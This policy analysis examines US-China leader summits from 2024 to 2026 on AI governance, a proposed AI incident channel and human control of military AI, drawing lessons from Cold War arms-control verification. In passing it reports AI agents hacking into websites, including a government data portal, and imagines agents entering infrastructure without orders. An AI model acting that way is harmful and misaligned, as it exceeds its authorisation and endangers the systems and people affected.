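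Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The whole meeting lasted 90 minutes according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), or about two hours according to Asia Financial, and also covered trade, Taiwan, cybercrime and Russia's war. In that time, working through interpreters, the leaders could hardly have drafted a sentence on nuclear command that both governments were willing to publish. Officials had almost certainly agreed on the sentence beforehand, so Lima was a prepared summit on this point.

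The pledge required little of Washington, because the Biden administration had already adopted the same rule for American forces in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's statement of nuclear policy. China's acceptance of the rule was new. American officials had pressed Beijing for months to discuss nuclear arms, with little success. The pledge let the Chinese government address nuclear risk without discussing how many warheads it had.

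The White House statement also recorded that the leaders wanted to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". That is vaguer still because it doesn't identify any system or decision, so neither side could ever show that the other had broken it.

Sullivan called the nuclear statement an important first step, but it remained a pledge. Biden had two months left in office, and the presidents announced no talks on what human control would require.

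### Busan and Beijing

Trump and Xi held the first meeting of Trump's second term in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The summit was fairly well prepared on trade, as negotiators had worked out the main terms in Kuala Lumpur a few days earlier. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists Chinese commitments on fentanyl ingredients, rare earths, American chip companies and market access. The summit produced no agreement on AI, which the Chinese account mentioned only as one of several fields where the countries might cooperate.

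The leaders went further during Trump's state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, when they agreed to start talks between their governments on AI governance, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says the visit put AI on a more pragmatic footing. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* counted the creation of institutions to manage mutual vulnerabilities among the summit's most important but least noticed results.

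The two governments' accounts of the Beijing summit also differed on subjects other than AI. Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* notes that the American fact sheet recorded a shared goal of removing nuclear weapons from North Korea, which the Chinese statements did not confirm. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) and the Chinese readout both promise a constructive relationship of "strategic stability", but the two sides used the phrase differently. American strategists usually mean a balance in which neither side would gain from a nuclear first strike, while Beijing also applied it to politics and economics. Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity".

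The Beijing agreement on AI was an instruction to officials, not a pledge of restraint or an incident channel. The officials carried it out four months later, which is modest evidence that leaders can usefully start work they are not equipped to do themselves.

### The September dialogue and incident channel

Officials had settled most of the AI results before Xi arrived in Washington on 23 September. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who oversees China's economic policy, led the first AI dialogue, according to Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The dialogue took place during the eighth round of US-China trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) described the talks on 21 September as groundwork for possible agreements at the summit.

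Expectations were low. Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, had told Reuters that a first meeting might settle basic terms such as the definition of a frontier model. The texts published after the summit do not define the term, but the delegations agreed on a channel for what UDN calls major AI emergencies and on another round of talks before the end of the year.

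The presidents then endorsed this result, and each government published its own list of outcomes. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September. Xinhua published the Chinese version a day later in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The Korea Times quotes the American wording.

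| Point | American fact sheet | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
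| Preferred term | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No such agreement |

The two readouts are so similar that officials evidently worked from a common draft. This means they had prepared for AI at the Washington summit, which many people who watched the banquet and military parades might not have guessed.

The difference between "AI" and "super intelligence" could matter later. An accident involving a small model that steers drones would clearly be an AI incident, but a lawyer could argue that it had nothing to do with super intelligence. For now Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the disagreement is mostly about whose term the two countries adopt. He said in November that Xi liked the term too, but Xi's own readouts still referred to AI.

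Neither text defines an incident. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) notes that the American fact sheet also gives no operating procedure and names no agency to run the channel. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would staff the channel on each side.

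At a dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the channel would carry rapid warnings of serious AI incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Each side should be able to warn the other about incidents involving its own models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

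These gaps matter in the kind of case the channel is meant for. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, imagined AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure without orders from either government. OpenAI had recently admitted that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If such agents entered a Chinese power company's control network, the American government could warn Beijing only after the developer noticed and reported the intrusion. An official would then have to decide whether it was serious enough to warn Beijing about, and find someone there with the authority to call off a response.

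Bessent's phrase about each side's own models raises another difficulty, because many Chinese models are free to download. If criminals in a third country used one to attack an American hospital, the Chinese government might not know about it and might reasonably say it had nothing to report.

A state that had ordered an attack could also use the channel to claim the attack was an accident. The other side would want logs or other evidence before believing this, and the published texts don't mention any duty to provide such evidence.

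Washington and Moscow were more precise in 1971. They promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. That definition left room for argument, but a duty officer could apply it without legal advice. It was also easier to write, because a nuclear detonation is a much clearer event than unintended behaviour by a computer program.

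Even a well-defined communication line works only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart on a secure line, but the Chinese side declined. According to Xinhua, the two militaries agreed in September 2026 to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Because economic officials are in charge of the AI dialogue, an incident with a military AI system might fall under this separate memorandum, which officials had yet to finish.

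The incident channel agreed in September is unfinished. By 19 November, The Straits Times described it only as an agreement in principle to explore a way for the two countries to notify each other, with its scope and operation still unclear.

### The unwritten understanding in Shenzhen

Human control of AI was on the agenda before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In his speech on 10 November, Bessent had said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. UDN reports that officials had held several rounds of preparation, in person and online, on the agenda and participants for the next AI dialogue.

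The leaders had about an hour. The official accounts and their own remarks mention the Board of Trade, farm exports, Iran and the Strait of Hormuz, Taiwan, drugs, migration, fraud and AI. If interpreters repeated every sentence, the two men had roughly half an hour of speech for eight subjects, or less than four minutes per subject on average. They could have endorsed a principle in that time but not worked out what it meant.

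No agreed text on military AI has appeared. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. The public knows of it mainly because Bessent described it on CNBC the next day, and he gave more than one version.

The three versions set different rules. In the first, quoted in a Reuters report in The Straits Times, humans should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the second, AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". In the third, neither country should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The first would cover software that reroutes supply trucks. The second depends on what counts as major, and a single drone strike or a cyberattack on a power station might or might not count. The third would let a general order an offensive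 and leave every later choice of target to a machine, because a person had been involved in launching it.

The Chinese account is broader but contains less agreement. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against the safety risks of AI, and should ensure that it always remains under human control. The passage includes no mention of military decisions and no reply from Trump. Xi's remark is compatible with Bessent's account but doesn't confirm it.

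Bessent is a fairly good witness, because he leads the American side of the AI dialogue, travelled with Trump and spoke soon after the meeting. But he was presenting the result as one of the trip's main achievements, so he had a reason to make it sound substantial. China has not confirmed his account, most likely because the leaders agreed on a general principle and Bessent put it into words that Beijing had not approved. Chinese officials may also have preferred to leave the point about military use out of their readout.

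The Lima pledge shows what preparation can add. It covers a single decision, the use of nuclear weapons, and both governments published it. The Shenzhen understanding could apply to almost everything an army does, but it has no written text and only one government has described it, so it is a much weaker basis for accusing either side of a breach.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act faster than an opponent. He warned that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations. None of Bessent's three versions would rule out such reliance.

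On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. Even if they had, both governments would find compliance hard to check, because the same weapon can operate with or without a person's approval. The Shenzhen understanding is a pledge, and the meeting was close to an unstructured summit on this subject, because the topic was on the agenda but the leaders apparently had no draft.

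### Trump's joint guardrails

Trump used stronger words than Bessent but gave fewer details. After the Shenzhen meeting, he told NBC that he and Xi agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI, according to The Korea Times. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that Trump said both leaders wanted regulations. Yet on the same day he had told the APEC summit that he opposed "globalist" AI regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

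At a White House press conference on 20 November, Trump said super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not explain what the guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

His remarks can be reconciled, because a president can reject rules that an international body writes for everyone and still accept a few that he makes with one rival. At the same press conference, Trump described the United States and China as the only leading countries in AI, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Cui Fan, a Chinese economist quoted in the article, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its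 technological advantage.

"Joint guardrails" could mean the understanding on military AI, which Bessent was describing on television that day. It could also mean the exchange of testing methods planned for the AI dialogue, or new limits on what companies may develop. New limits are the least likely meaning, because Trump repeated that "whoever wins SI wins" and Bessent stressed that American laboratories had to stay ahead. Trump's use of the future tense suggests he was announcing an intention. Until officials say what the guardrails are, his statement is less than a pledge, because nobody could tell what would count as keeping it.

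Domestic politics may explain why Trump began to sound more careful about AI, regardless of what Xi had told him. According to KJZZ, Trump had just replaced the White House cyber director after a series of technology outages, and voters from both parties had opposed the unlimited growth of data centres in that month's midterm elections.

### Follow-up on AI and on trade

The two governments have held at least one round of the AI dialogue, in September, before the summit that announced it. Officials were planning a second round in November, separate from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, although the Korea Times took the promised November exchange to mean that meeting. UDN reports that both governments had confirmed the separate session for 27 November. It is unconfirmed whether it took place.

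Trade officials moved faster. Trump and Xi agreed in May to create the Board of Trade, which began work in late September and held its first full meeting by video on 13 November. Its agriculture group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, within five days of the Shenzhen summit, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The group has a defined subject and officials who already know how to discuss it. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that farm trade is relatively easy to advance and that the two sides may start with easy subjects to build trust.

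The dialogue on AI has some of the same advantages. Its leaders are senior, they already meet for other reasons, and each has direct access to his president. But they are responsible for trade and finance and might not be able to commit their countries' armed forces to anything. Bessent also has conflicting tasks. Mint reports that his Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the chip rule that the Commerce Department issued three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

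Running the dialogue within the trade consultations protects it only while trade talks go well. The current trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027. If it collapsed, the two delegations could lose their setting for discussing AI for reasons unrelated to AI.

### The three-way meeting with Putin

Trump and Xi met Putin the same afternoon in a lakeside villa in Shenzhen. It was the first meeting of all three countries' leaders, and Trump had pushed for it, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). The plan had been public since October, so officials had about a month to prepare, compared with eleven days before the Reykjavik summit. Scripps News, citing the Kremlin, reports that Trump also talked to Putin separately for 35 to 45 minutes.

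The three-way meeting lasted 70 to 90 minutes, depending on the account. Ozimek (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* that it ended at about 5:50 p.m. and that Trump boarded his plane home about an hour later. All three governments published a joint declaration, and their versions differ mainly in the order of the names.

It isn't clear when officials drafted the declaration. But the three governments had to agree on wording in three languages on four unrelated subjects and get it approved at home. They could hardly have done that in one evening, so most of the text was probably ready before the leaders sat down. If so, the summit looked improvised but was prepared in advance, and the text required very little of any government.

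Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) reproduces the four points. The leaders called for reform of the United Nations, planned to increase supplies of refined petroleum and objected to the reach of the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

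The declaration does not mention AI, which was a missed chance, though perhaps a small one. The American and Chinese governments had affirmed in Lima that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, and a three-way statement on nuclear risk was an obvious place to ask Russia to do the same.

Reagan used the sentence on nuclear war in his 1984 State of the Union address, and he and Gorbachev repeated it in their joint statement in Geneva the next year. China, Russia, the United States, Britain and France had already published it together in January 2022. Less than two months later, Russia invaded Ukraine and Putin ordered his nuclear forces onto a higher state of alert. This suggests that endorsing the sentence does little to restrain governments.

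The promised dialogue could be worth more, because China has long refused three-way talks on reducing nuclear weapons. But the declaration sets no reductions and no timetable for negotiations (Lotz, 2026, *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*), although Trump's stated aim was denuclearisation. The following day, Chinese experts still called three-way negotiations unfair and unrealistic. Like the Lima statement, a dialogue on risk lets Beijing take part without discussing the size of its arsenal.

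| Feature | Washington: AI dialogue and channel | Shenzhen: military AI | Three-way meeting: nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Officials had discussed AI days before | Bessent had named human judgement as a topic | Trump had named denuclearisation as his aim |
| Draft text | Almost certainly a common draft | None known | Probably a draft before the meeting |
| Expert preparation | One round of official talks | Some, for the wider AI dialogue | Unclear |
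| Mandate for follow-up | Named officials and a month for the next round | None announced | A dialogue with no date |
| Result | Incident channel | Pledge | Pledge |

The fifth feature is which advisers were in the room to correct their leaders, and it is the hardest to establish for all three. Bessent and Lutnick were on the Asian trip, but that doesn't show who spoke when AI came up.

### How each side judged the results

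Trump told NBC that the three-way meeting was "a 12" on a scale of zero to ten, and he spoke of the relationships he had built. Xi called it "positive, constructive and fruitful", according to Scripps News, and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the powers had found a "new paradigm" for dealing with each other and would keep coordinating at working level. Putin, the most restrained, acknowledged that the declaration had no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it. His description is the most accurate of the three, although he had little need to exaggerate because the meeting had already ended part of his isolation.

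Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, told reporters it was positive to reaffirm the sentence on nuclear war, but added, "We need much more than rhetoric." The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, objected to the format. He compared it to the Yalta conference of 1945, where three leaders helped to decide the future of countries that were not in the room, and said there would be no peace without Europe. His objection resembles the allied complaints after Reykjavik, although this meeting had decided almost nothing about the allies.

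Some analysts think China has gained the most from the year's summits. Kuo Yu-jen of Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University said the summits had served Xi's goal, "which was to keep dragging things out and keep talking". Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, thinks the United States has gained nothing strategically. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* reports that China had made only a fraction of the farm purchases it promised, other than soybeans, and that rare-earth shipments were far below their earlier level.

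Their criticism is stronger on trade than on AI. Delayed grain purchases cost American farmers money, but American companies can keep building models while AI talks are delayed, and Washington kept tightening its chip controls throughout. The AI talks do not seem to have favoured China so far. The more serious worry is that both governments may treat the talks as a substitute for limits that neither wants.

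Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP before the Shenzhen meeting that Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier for him to approve discussions on AI. Chan also called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The results support both judgements, since Trump has approved every form of talk but has not approved any limit on development.

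Chinese scholars were more hopeful, but they judged the process by what officials would do next. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University said working teams should now put the presidents' understandings into practice. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions that can settle disputes without the presidents.

Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in December, which Trump is hosting in Miami. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reports that they confirmed the plan in September. This is their last scheduled meeting before the trade truce expires, so AI will have to compete with tariffs, soybeans and rare earths for their attention.

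## How a leaders' understanding becomes a verification regime

If Trump and Xi meet in Miami as planned, they could repeat the principle they reportedly agreed on in Shenzhen or order officials to turn it into a rule that each side can check. The second option takes seven steps.

| Step | What it settles | What goes wrong if leaders leave it open |
|---|---|---|
| Named negotiators | Who may speak for each state, and on what | Officials wait for a counterpart, as the Americans did for seven months after the Singapore summit |
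| Agreed definitions | What the limit covers | Each side keeps the promise it thinks it made |
| Exchange of data | How much each side has at the start | Nobody can measure a promised cut |
| Trial inspections | Whether a method works and what it reveals | Inspectors discover its faults in the middle of a real accusation |
| A text | What each side must do, and by when | The next leader inherits only memories of a conversation |
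| Approval at home | Legal force, money and access to private property | A legislature or ministry blocks the deal after the leaders have announced it |
| A body for disputes | Who hears a complaint | Every complaint goes to the leaders or the press |

Governments can take these steps in a different order, or several at once. The United States and the Soviet Union completed all of them for intermediate-range missiles within about three years of Reykjavik, a summit that had ended without an agreement.

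### Separating the missiles from missile defence

Gorbachev left Reykjavik still tying an agreement on intermediate-range missiles to limits on missile defence. In *National Security Decision Directive 260*, published by the Office of the Historian, Reagan condemned this link as a package aimed at "killing" the Strategic Defense Initiative.

In early February 1987 a group from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, visited Moscow. It included the former secretaries of state Henry Kissinger and Cyrus Vance. Marshal Akhromeyev told them that the package still stood, and they replied that no progress was possible on that basis. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that the Soviet position changed before the end of the month. On 25 February Alexander Yakovlev, an adviser to Gorbachev, urged him in a memorandum to separate the subjects. His reasons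 were mostly political. The Iran–Contra scandal over secret arms sales had weakened Reagan, and Yakovlev thought only a major new offer would bring the administration to serious talks before its term ended. The Soviet Union was also about to resume nuclear tests, and a new offer would limit the damage to its image in Europe. The Politburo agreed the next day, and Moscow announced the change on 28 February.

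No negotiator in Geneva could have made this decision, because it meant dropping a condition that Gorbachev himself had set. Once he dropped it, officials could work quickly. Four days later, according to the US Department of Defense, the American delegation presented a draft treaty with a detailed inspection plan. The Soviet delegation presented its own draft in April.

The talks also showed how a negotiator's instructions can delay a deal. When Secretary of State Shultz visited Moscow in April, Gorbachev accepted the American idea of eliminating both intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles worldwide. Shultz did not take up the offer, probably because his instructions did not authorize him to. The NATO allies debated the idea until June, and Gorbachev announced it as his formal position in late July.

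### Definitions and lists

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in Washington on 8 December 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Moscow put the range of its SS-23 missile at 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit, but Shultz wanted the treaty to include it. Gorbachev gave way, and his military criticised him heavily for it. The treaty names every missile type that the two sides had to destroy, including the SS-23, so inspectors did not have to establish the SS-23's range. The Soviet Union destroyed 239 SS-23s.

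Negotiators on AI could similarly name particular data centres and set a threshold for new ones. Listing models would be less useful, because developers replace them within months.

West Germany's 72 Pershing IA missiles caused another dispute, because their warheads belonged to the United States. The Soviet delegation wanted those warheads in the treaty, and the Americans refused to bargain over an ally's weapons. On 26 August Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised to dismantle the missiles if the two superpowers destroyed theirs. Reagan later wrote that he had privately appealed to Kohl to do so. The promise and its fulfilment stayed outside the treaty. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* records that the treaty's inspectors did not verify the destruction of other countries' missiles.

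Each superpower gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bases, and had to update it every six months. The Soviet list contained 5,439 items, including 1,846 missiles and 825 launchers at 130 sites, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Such a list gives inspectors a specific claim to test. If it shows 40 launchers at a base and they find 41, they have evidence of an error or a breach, which the count alone would not give them.

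### Rehearsals, inspections and complaints

The two militaries had little experience of receiving each other's inspectors, so each held practice inspections. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Briefings, Testimony, Decisions*, American teams began a month of mock inspections at their own bases on 7 April 1988. Soviet teams held similar exercises. Specialists from the two countries met that spring to agree on equipment and procedures.

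The rehearsals began before the Senate had approved the treaty. Approval was uncertain, because the Senate had never approved SALT II, the strategic arms treaty that President Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in 1979. Senators who worried about European security delayed the INF Treaty, according to the diplomatic history *Milestones*, but the Senate approved it on 27 May. Reagan and Gorbachev brought it into force in Moscow on 1 June.

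Inspectors set out 30 days later. The Federation of American Scientists' *First American Inspections* notes that each side could have only 200 approved inspectors at a time for these visits and had to name them in advance. By 29 August they had visited every declared site and compared what they saw with the lists. An official of the American inspection agency, quoted by the National Academies, said his teams recorded their findings and sent them to Washington, where others judged whether the Soviet Union had complied. This kept the inspectors out of political arguments.

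Soviet crews destroyed the first missiles on 22 July, with an American team watching. Thirty Soviet inspectors had moved to Utah to monitor the gates of the Hercules plant, which made Pershing II missiles. According to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, they checked every departing vehicle that was long enough to hold a banned missile. The Americans kept a similar watch at Votkinsk, a factory near the Urals in an area then closed to foreigners.

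The Soviet Union destroyed its last declared SS-20 on 11 May 1991, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. By then it had destroyed 889 intermediate-range and 957 shorter-range missiles, and the total of 1,846 matched its original list. The United States destroyed 677 intermediate-range and 169 shorter-range missiles. The treaty allowed both sides to keep the nuclear warheads.

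A joint body, the Special Verification Commission, heard complaints and settled procedures. The treaty did not define how the commission should work, and the commission agreed on its own rules only in December 1988. By then, according to the Federation of American Scientists, inspectors had carried out more than 200 inspections under provisional procedures, which took another year to finalize. Governments can therefore start inspecting before they have finished every procedure, provided they already have a common definition and each other's lists.

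The commission met 26 times over 13 years, and the parties amended the inspection procedures 16 times, according to International Information Programs, an American government information service. They could settle what equipment an inspector could carry without involving Reagan or Gorbachev. This comes close to the standard Sun Chenghao set in The Straits Times for the American–Chinese summits, that they should produce institutions able to settle disputes without the presidents.

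The commission had much less success with an accusation of deliberate cheating. In 2014 the United States declared that Russia had violated the treaty with a new cruise missile, which Russia denied. The commission discussed the charge in November 2016 but made no progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Inspectors could not settle the matter either. The treaty had no end date, but its short-notice inspections ended in 2001, after the yearly quota had fallen from 20 to 10, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

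### Measuring each other's nuclear tests

The two governments also tried out a verification method while they were still negotiating how to use it. In 1974 they had signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The United States had not ratified it, partly because officials disagreed about how accurately they could measure Soviet tests from a distance.

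Gorbachev reopened the subject in 1985 by halting Soviet tests and inviting Reagan to do the same. Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, describe why this failed at first. Gorbachev wrote to Reagan only a day before he announced the halt on television, so American officials took it for a publicity stunt. Reagan invited Soviet observers to the Nevada test site, and the Soviet news agency dismissed the invitation as a distraction. But experts from the two sides met six times between July 1986 and July 1987, and Bidgood and Revill think the halt helped bring those meetings about.

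In August and September 1988 each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site in the Joint Verification Experiment. They used a hydrodynamic method, in which engineers lower a cable into the ground near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the wave's speed shows how powerful the explosion was. Priestley, Walter and colleagues also recorded the Soviet test at four seismic stations up to 750 kilometres away (*Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, 1990). Scientists can compare close and distant measurements of the same explosion to learn how reliable the distant ones are. The treaty finally took effect in December 1990.

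The experiment was easier to accept than a general right of inspection because it committed neither side to a new limit, and each host chose the site and knew what the visitors would bring. But governments can use technical doubts to delay a limit they don't want. In their account of the test-ban talks, van der Vink and Paine argue that supporters of continued testing misrepresented the uncertainty in seismic measurements as a fatal flaw. A government that opposed limits on AI could likewise keep asking for one more trial, unless the two sides had agreed in advance on a deadline and a standard for success.

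### The reductions of 1991

On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced large cuts in tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges and are meant for the battlefield. The United States would destroy the ground-launched ones and remove the rest from surface ships and attack submarines. Bush said he would do this whether or not the Soviet Union followed. He had telephoned Gorbachev before the broadcast, and eight days later Gorbachev announced similar cuts, although they had no negotiated text.

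The two governments acted quickly because they feared that the Soviet state would lose control of its weapons as it collapsed. Sokov and Potter (2018) estimate in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* that the announcements led to the reduction of at least 25,000 tactical weapons. They consider this a success and a deeper reduction than any treaty has achieved.

They also show how little outsiders could confirm. Both sides had promised to move some warheads into "central storage". The Americans took this to mean places far from the bases where missiles and aircraft were kept. The Russians took it to mean any store under the defence ministry's nuclear department, even one at a naval base whose ships could carry the weapons. Negotiating a definition would probably have exposed the difference quickly.

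The missing numbers caused more lasting uncertainty. In 2004 Russia said it had cut its tactical weapons by 75%, but gave no starting figure. That cut would have left about 5,500 weapons if Russia had started with almost 22,000, as an unofficial estimate suggested, but only 3,750 if it had started with 15,000. American satellites could watch ships and bases, but they couldn't count warheads in a bunker.

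Russia announced later in 2004 that it no longer considered itself bound by its promises, which it called a gesture of goodwill. Sokov and Potter think it probably completed the cuts anyway, two or three years later. Gorbachev had offered in 1991 to negotiate a legally binding treaty with verification, but Washington was not ready for such talks, and the Soviet Union collapsed within three months.

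Bush could accept this uncertainty because his decision did not depend on Soviet compliance. He thought the weapons had lost much of their military value, and he wanted to save money. President Richard Nixon had been in a similar position in 1969, when he gave up biological weapons that his advisers considered of little use. His decision helped produce the Biological Weapons Convention three years later. The Soviet Union signed the convention, which has no inspections, and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Nixon's decision still made sense for the United States, even though it did not restrain the Soviet Union.

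### AI measures that could follow the 1991 model

These cases suggest that leaders who announce an AI measure without a treaty should choose one their state would be willing to take even if its rival did not, and that it helps if the rival can see the result.

| Measure | Would a state take it alone? | Could the rival see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing methods for testing dangerous abilities | Yes, if the methods don't help attackers | Yes |
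| Protecting model weights against theft | Yes | Only in part, since details would help thieves |
| Keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons | Probably, because an error would endanger its own people | Hardly at all |
| Shutting down a large data centre | Rarely | Yes, but the owner could restart it within hours |
| Capping the compute used in training | Only if it feared the technology more than its rival | Only at large sites |

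The first two measures are good candidates. The third resembles the cuts of 1991, because each side has its own reasons to keep the promise even though neither can verify it. A cap on training is a poor candidate because a state that kept to it while its rival did not could fall behind, and a cancelled training run, unlike a destroyed warhead, can be restarted the next day.

Conditions are also worse than in 1991. Bidgood and Revill advise governments to act when both sides are at similar stages of military modernisation, and to choose measures that are costly and hard to reverse. They base this advice on only three cases, so it is more a set of hypotheses than a tested rule. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had largely finished their build-ups, whereas American and Chinese developers are still expanding theirs.

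In demonstrative verification, a state shows that it has kept its promise without any agreement requiring it to do so. Washington or Beijing could invite foreign engineers to one data centre and let them watch its owner retire older chips. This would prove little about other sites, but it would give the rival better evidence than a speech.

### Speed and detail

Supporters of informal summits argue that treaty talks are too slow for AI. Preliminary talks on intermediate-range missiles began in 1980, seven years before the treaty was signed. Even counting from the Reykjavik summit, the treaty took 14 months to sign and almost 21 to reach its first inspection. If the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps halving every eight months, a developer who needed 29,000 chips for a 100-day training run at the time of a summit would need about 5,000 to match it in the same time by the first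 inspection. A cap negotiated over those months could therefore fail to restrain what it was meant to restrain.

Supporters also point out that only leaders can overrule their agencies. Defense Secretary Weinberger wanted to keep some intermediate-range missiles with non-nuclear warheads, but Reagan refused. In 1991 some American officials were sceptical of Bush's plan, but Bidgood and Revill cite an account in which saying no "was not an option". Gorbachev's authority had limits by then. When his advisers considered scrapping all Soviet nuclear bombers, the defence minister, a former air force officer, rejected the idea.

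Critics reply that a deal's value depends on its definitions, which leaders rarely know enough to write. The dispute over central storage concerned warehouses, which are much easier to describe than AI. If leaders agree to keep humans involved in "major" military operations without defining "major", someone else must decide which operations the agreement covers.

A personal understanding can also lapse when a leader leaves office. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that their countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times. His term ends in January 2029, so his assurance offers little to a Chinese planner deciding what to build in the 2030s. The promises of 1991 outlasted Gorbachev, who lost office that December, because Boris Yeltsin repeated them and Russia had its own reasons to reduce the weapons. A successor bound by a promise to hold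 back valuable AI systems would have more reason to break it than Yeltsin had.

A formal treaty does not necessarily solve these problems. In 2001 President George W. Bush proposed deep nuclear cuts without a formal agreement, while Putin wanted a binding treaty. They signed one the following year, but it added no inspections, and Sokov and Potter describe it as extremely short and close to a joint statement.

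The argument about speed best supports having leaders start the work, because they can quickly appoint negotiators, set deadlines and approve a trial. It gives less support for having them settle the technical terms themselves, because a bad definition can waste more time than it saves. Negotiators could deal with rapid change by letting a joint commission lower a compute cap every year. But the INF commission had a narrower role. It amended inspection procedures and did not change the treaty's central ban. An American president would have to persuade the Senate to let a body half staffed by Chinese officials change a limit on American companies.

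### Who else has to keep the promise

Governments would need laws as well as a president's word. Congress passed a law in 1998 that lets international chemical weapons inspectors into private American plants, with a warrant if the owner refuses. AI inspections would probably need a similar law and money for the inspectors. Congress could also undermine a deal by refusing to relax export rules that prevent joint work on chips.

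The companies would have to keep records, admit inspectors and report incidents. Hercules, which accepted Soviet inspectors at its gates, made missiles for the US government. A leading AI developer has commercial customers, and its most valuable secrets are inside the computers under inspection. The Chinese government can pressure its companies more directly, but foreigners have fewer ways to find out whether those companies have obeyed. Neither government can recall a model once a company has published its weights.

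Rules on military use depend most on the armed forces, because a promise of human control has little effect until it appears in their orders, their training and the software they buy. Defence ministries would therefore have to join the American–Chinese dialogue, which economic officials lead.

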